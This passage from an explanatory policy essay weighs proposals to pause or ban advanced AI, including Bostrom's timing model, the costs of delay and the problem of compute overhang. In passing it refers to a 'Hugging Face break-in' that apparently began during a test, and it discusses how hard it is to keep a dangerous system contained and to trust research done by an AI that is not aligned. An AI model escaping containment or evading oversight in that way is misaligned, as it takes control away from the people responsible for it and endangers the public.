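| US Act, pause | A new department has its staff and rules | The president and the department | Jobs filled, rules published | Yes |
| 2025 statement | Scientists broadly agree on safety and the public strongly approves | Nobody named | Surveys and polls | Doubtful |
| MIRI draft | Alignment methods have a long record of success, among other conditions | The United States and China | Years of research results | Partly |
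| US Act, permanent ban | Congress repeals it | Congress and the president | None set | No condition to meet |
| *Dune* | Never | Nobody | None | No condition to meet |

A fixed end date is the easiest condition to apply to a ban, but it has nothing to do with safety. If laboratories had paused in March 2023 and written no safety rules by September, governments would have had to choose between extending the pause and ending it without those rules.

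Anyone could check whether the Sanders and Casar bill's new department had its staff and rules, but that wouldn't show that advanced AI was safe. Setting up the department might also take a long time. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and the bureau opened a year later but had no Senate-confirmed director until July 2013. A closer precedent is the US government's pause in funding experiments that might make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous. The pause lasted from October 2014 to December 2017, when officials finished a new review procedure. Only a handful of projects went through that procedure in the next few years.

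The 2025 statement doesn't specify who would decide when the ban could end. A survey of researchers could measure scientific agreement, but the statement's supporters haven't said what result would be enough. There was no consensus on safety in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, where 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. Public support is easier to measure, though poll results depend on how the question is worded.

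Scher and colleagues give the most detailed conditions for ending a ban. They want an alignment field that has been solving problems for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest that governments create a single, globally monitored development project, so that ending the ban would not start a new race. World leaders could add other requirements, such as a plan for mass unemployment. Meeting these conditions could take decades. Because the treaty's council acts by consensus, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place after the other was satisfied.

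Landes points out that only a new law could undo the permanent part of the Sanders and Casar bill. A company would probably find it easier to argue that its product didn't quite "exceed" human performance than to get such a law passed, much as the Ixians in *Dune* sold devices that barely complied. Legislators can't count on a discovery like the one that let the Federation lift its ban in *Star Trek: Picard*.

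### Safety research during a halt

Researchers could do a lot of alignment work on existing models during a halt, though the MIRI draft's limits on research might apply to some of their ideas.

The harder problem is that nobody can test a method for controlling superintelligence on a superintelligence without building one. Scher and colleagues expect the worst alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure. Even after a long record of success on weaker systems, someone would have to decide whether to build a superintelligence without knowing if the method would work on it.

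The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, draws nearly the opposite lesson from this problem. He thinks researchers will learn fastest once they have an AGI-level system to study, because they can examine its weights and use it to help with the research. So he wants developers to reach that point quickly and pause there.

There is little evidence on how much extra time helps. Anthropic says it used its recent delay to fix security problems. According to Common Dreams, Sam Altman said in an interview around the start of September 2026 that OpenAI had "needed more time to catch up with safety, alignment, and security". So the companies have useful work to do in a pause. But fixing security flaws is ordinary engineering, and progress on it is little guide to how fast anyone could solve alignment.

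AI systems might shorten the wait by doing the alignment research themselves. OpenAI set up a team for this, called Superalignment, and later disbanded it. Anthropic has one too. Scher and colleagues call the plan a gamble because early AGIs may not be good enough at the research, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People would also have reason to doubt the results if the systems weren't aligned themselves. AI systems do considerably more research now than when Scher and colleagues wrote this in 2025, so a short pause is more plausible than it was, but the worry about trusting the results is as strong as ever.

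### What people would go without

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, called a ban on AI advances a profound mistake. It argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Some of the medical research would continue under the Sanders and Casar bill, since a model that only designs proteins would probably stay legal. The country would lose general models that could run a whole research program, and nobody knows how much future medicine depends on them. Even Bostrom, who is eager for the benefits, doubts that systems just short of AGI would cut death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients.

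President Trump's objection is mainly about growth. He told the United Nations that AI would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as Common Dreams reports. Suppose he is partly right and advanced AI would add one percentage point to the annual growth of the world economy, which produces more than $110 trillion a year. A pause that postponed this by a year would leave the world about 1% poorer in every later year, a loss of more than $1 trillion annually.

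AI companies could keep selling their existing models under the MIRI draft, so they wouldn't immediately lose all their sales. Their investors would lose more, because they have paid for growth that the ban would rule out. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would impose costs on industry and financial markets. A company with the best model when the ban began might do well, since no competitor could release a better one.

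A ban would give power to the officials who grant exemptions. During the pause on virus research, the National Institutes of Health allowed about half of the 21 projects it had stopped to resume. The Department of Artificial Intelligence would decide which companies got charters, and each decision could be worth billions of dollars to the applicant. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese officials would decide which training methods were acceptable for everybody else. Bostrom is particularly worried about national security exemptions, which could move AI work from civilian companies into armed forces, where the public would know less about it and a faction might use it to seize power.

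### A worked example: one year's delay

Some of the harm from waiting would be deaths. The calculation below is an illustration, and only the numbers of deaths and people in it are measured.

About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would result in 6 million more deaths, or about 0.07% of the 8.2 billion people alive. Human extinction would kill all of them. So if we count only people now living, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points.

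| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk needed (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| One-year delay; AI prevents a tenth of deaths | 0.07 |
| AI prevents 1% of deaths | 0.007 |
| AI prevents half of deaths | 0.37 |
| The delay lasts ten years | 0.73 |
| The medical benefits have only a 50% chance of happening | 0.04 |
| Count years of life: 10 for each prevented death, 40 for each person lost to extinction | 0.02 |
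| Also count 100 billion people not yet born | 0.006 |

These figures are small compared with the risks that many experts discuss. Someone who put the risk of extinction at 10% would favor the delay if a year of safety work lowered it to 9.9%. Someone who put it at 0.05% would reject the delay, because there would be too little risk to remove. The dispute is therefore mostly about how dangerous AI is and whether waiting helps. If the extra year brought no progress on safety, the delay would cause 6 million deaths without reducing the risk.

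Whether a long delay is worthwhile depends most on whether future generations are counted. At today's rate, a hundred billion people would be born in roughly 750 years, and humanity might last far longer than that. If those people count, a very small cut in extinction risk would justify a long delay. But a ban that nobody ever lifted would also deprive them of AI's benefits, perhaps for centuries.

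The calculation also leaves out suffering, poverty and the chance that AI would make life much better without extending it. It leaves out disasters short of extinction, such as a dictatorship that uses AI to stay in power, and dangers that AI might help prevent, such as engineered pandemics.

### Bostrom's case for moving quickly

Bostrom reaches a bolder conclusion because he assumes much larger benefits. He supposes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or an average of about 1,400 more years of life. Without it, he says, the average person has about 40 years left. If launching it has a chance x of killing everyone at once, people gain expected years as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

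Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes the argument in the newsletter *Import AI 445* as accepting a "non-zero chance" of human extinction, which understates the risk it accepts. The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the cut-off would drop to 33%.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky heart surgery for a patient who will die without it. She can wait for a better surgeon but may die in the meantime. The comparison is a fair reply to people who treat a world without superintelligence as safe, but a patient normally consents to her operation, and most people would have no say in whether superintelligence is built.

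The 97% figure compares launching now with never launching, but the more practical question is how long to wait. Bostrom's basic formula for the best delay in years is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(d + r) / (d − s)]

Here p is the chance of extinction if we launched superintelligence today, r is how fast safety work reduces that chance, and d and s are the yearly death rates without and with superintelligence. He sets d at 1/40 and s at 1/1,400. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the formula gives a delay of about eight months.

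However, a death rate of 1/40, or 2.5%, would mean about 200 million deaths in the first year, more than three times the real number. Bostrom chose that rate to match 40 years of remaining life, but most of today's population is young and will die decades from now. A rate of about 0.9% is more realistic for the next decade, even allowing for the present population aging. With that rate and the same risks, the formula gives a delay of nearly ten years, which brings his simplest model much closer to the position of people who want a pause.

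Bostrom then builds more complicated models. Some value distant years less, which usually favors waiting, and others make life after superintelligence more pleasant, which favors hurrying. In the model that matters most for policy, safety work speeds up once an AGI-level system exists, progressing very fast for weeks or months and fairly fast for about another year before it slows down. The best plan is often to reach that point quickly and then pause for anything from a few months to a few years, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

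The speeds in that model are assumptions, though reasonable ones. The plan also assumes that developers can safely keep such a system in the laboratory while they study it. The Hugging Face break-in, which began during a test, suggests this is hard. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier because, once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains new ones.

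Bostrom thinks that people who are old, sick or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Olle Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, is 58 and fears that the race to superintelligence could kill him before he turns 65. He reads Bostrom's paper as an argument for speeding up, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. He and Bostrom disagree more about whether the race is likely to end in disaster than about how much an older person stands to gain.

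The paper's other weakness is that it considers only people alive now. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treated reducing the risk of extinction as humanity's main moral priority, at least from a viewpoint that counts future people. In a 2003 paper on delayed technology, he concluded that even very long delays can be worthwhile from that viewpoint if they make extinction less likely. In a forum post introducing the new paper, also called *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he had planned to cover that viewpoint but left it for later work that may never get done.

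Bostrom's defenders can reply that governments rarely give much weight to people who might live thousands of years from now. But voters do care about their grandchildren, including those not yet born. Bostrom says his models don't imply any particular policy.

### Chips and ideas that pile up

Bostrom worries, among other things, that progress could jump when a pause ends. During the pause, chipmakers may keep making better chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms, even though nobody is allowed to use them for a large training run. When the limit is lifted, developers could use all these improvements at once, and people wouldn't have had time to get used to the intermediate models. This stored-up capacity is usually called an overhang.

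Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs normally grows fivefold a year and that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, for a combined 15-fold gain. If both trends continued unseen through a two-year pause, the first run afterward could use 225 times as much effective compute as the last one before it. If available compute only doubled each year during the pause and algorithms became 1.6 times as efficient, the increase would be about tenfold, which is less than one year of normal progress.

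The size of an overhang depends on what a ban still allows. The 2023 letter would have paused only training, though six months was too short for a large overhang to build up. The Sanders and Casar bill would pause the development of advanced systems but not chip production or the publication of algorithms. Under the MIRI draft, research limits would slow new algorithms, and the United States and China could cap chip production. These limits are a strong reply to the worry about overhang, but they make the ban much more intrusive.

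An overhang could at most bring developers back to roughly where they would have been without a pause, because they would have no more chips or ideas than they would have had anyway. The pause would still have given people extra time for safety work, but they would then have to deal with several years of new abilities in a few months. Governments could soften this by raising the training limit in steps, perhaps tenfold at a time, and testing new models before each increase. None of the proposals sets out such a schedule, although the MIRI limits can be changed.

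Scher and colleagues at MIRI admit that leaving existing AI chips in place would also let a country break the treaty and try for superintelligence quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, rebuilding them might take a decade or more. The group decided against proposing this so that people could keep using today's AI.

No AI pause has lasted long enough to test the argument, but a pause in nuclear testing offers some support for it. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and carried out more than 50 tests by the end of the year, including the largest human-made explosion ever. Its engineers had evidently kept designing bombs during the pause. That pause had no inspections and no limits on research, so it resembles the 2023 letter more than the MIRI draft.

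### Other ways a pause could go wrong

Some people would rather save a pause for later. Bostrom fears that if governments pause too early and nothing happens, voters will think the pause was pointless and refuse another one when it matters. Amodei has made a similar criticism of the 2023 letter. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict when models will become dangerous. OpenAI's failure to catch warning signs before the Hugging Face break-in supports their view.

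Bostrom also suggests that calls for a pause could discredit the people who make them if no catastrophe follows. There has been little sign of this since 2023. Laboratories ignored that year's letter and no catastrophe came, yet several times as many people signed the 2025 statement, and legislators have since introduced bills that go much further.

Under a weak pause, companies might fill in forms for the new department while the dangerous work carried on under a different name or in another country. Enforcing a strict pause would require a great deal of surveillance, and a government might keep the surveillance powers after the danger had passed. Reducing either problem makes the other somewhat worse, so drafters have to decide which one they fear more.

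A pause might also be hard to end. Bostrom compares those in charge to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. They might always be healthy enough to prefer more research, because younger officials would replace them as they aged. Competing countries are unlikely to wait forever, but a joint ban enforced by the United States and China would remove much of the competition.

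Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research, which Lord Hunt cited in the Lords debate, shows how long a rule can last. Parliament adopted it in 1990. Scientists first kept embryos alive for nearly that long in 2016, and the limit is still in force. It may well be a good rule, but it will stay unless scientists who want to change it persuade a new Parliament.

Legislators could reverse that advantage by giving a pause an expiry date, so that its supporters would have to win a vote to renew it. The risk is that a deadlock could end a useful ban. In 1994 Congress banned many assault weapons for ten years, and in 2004 the ban lapsed because Congress didn't renew it.
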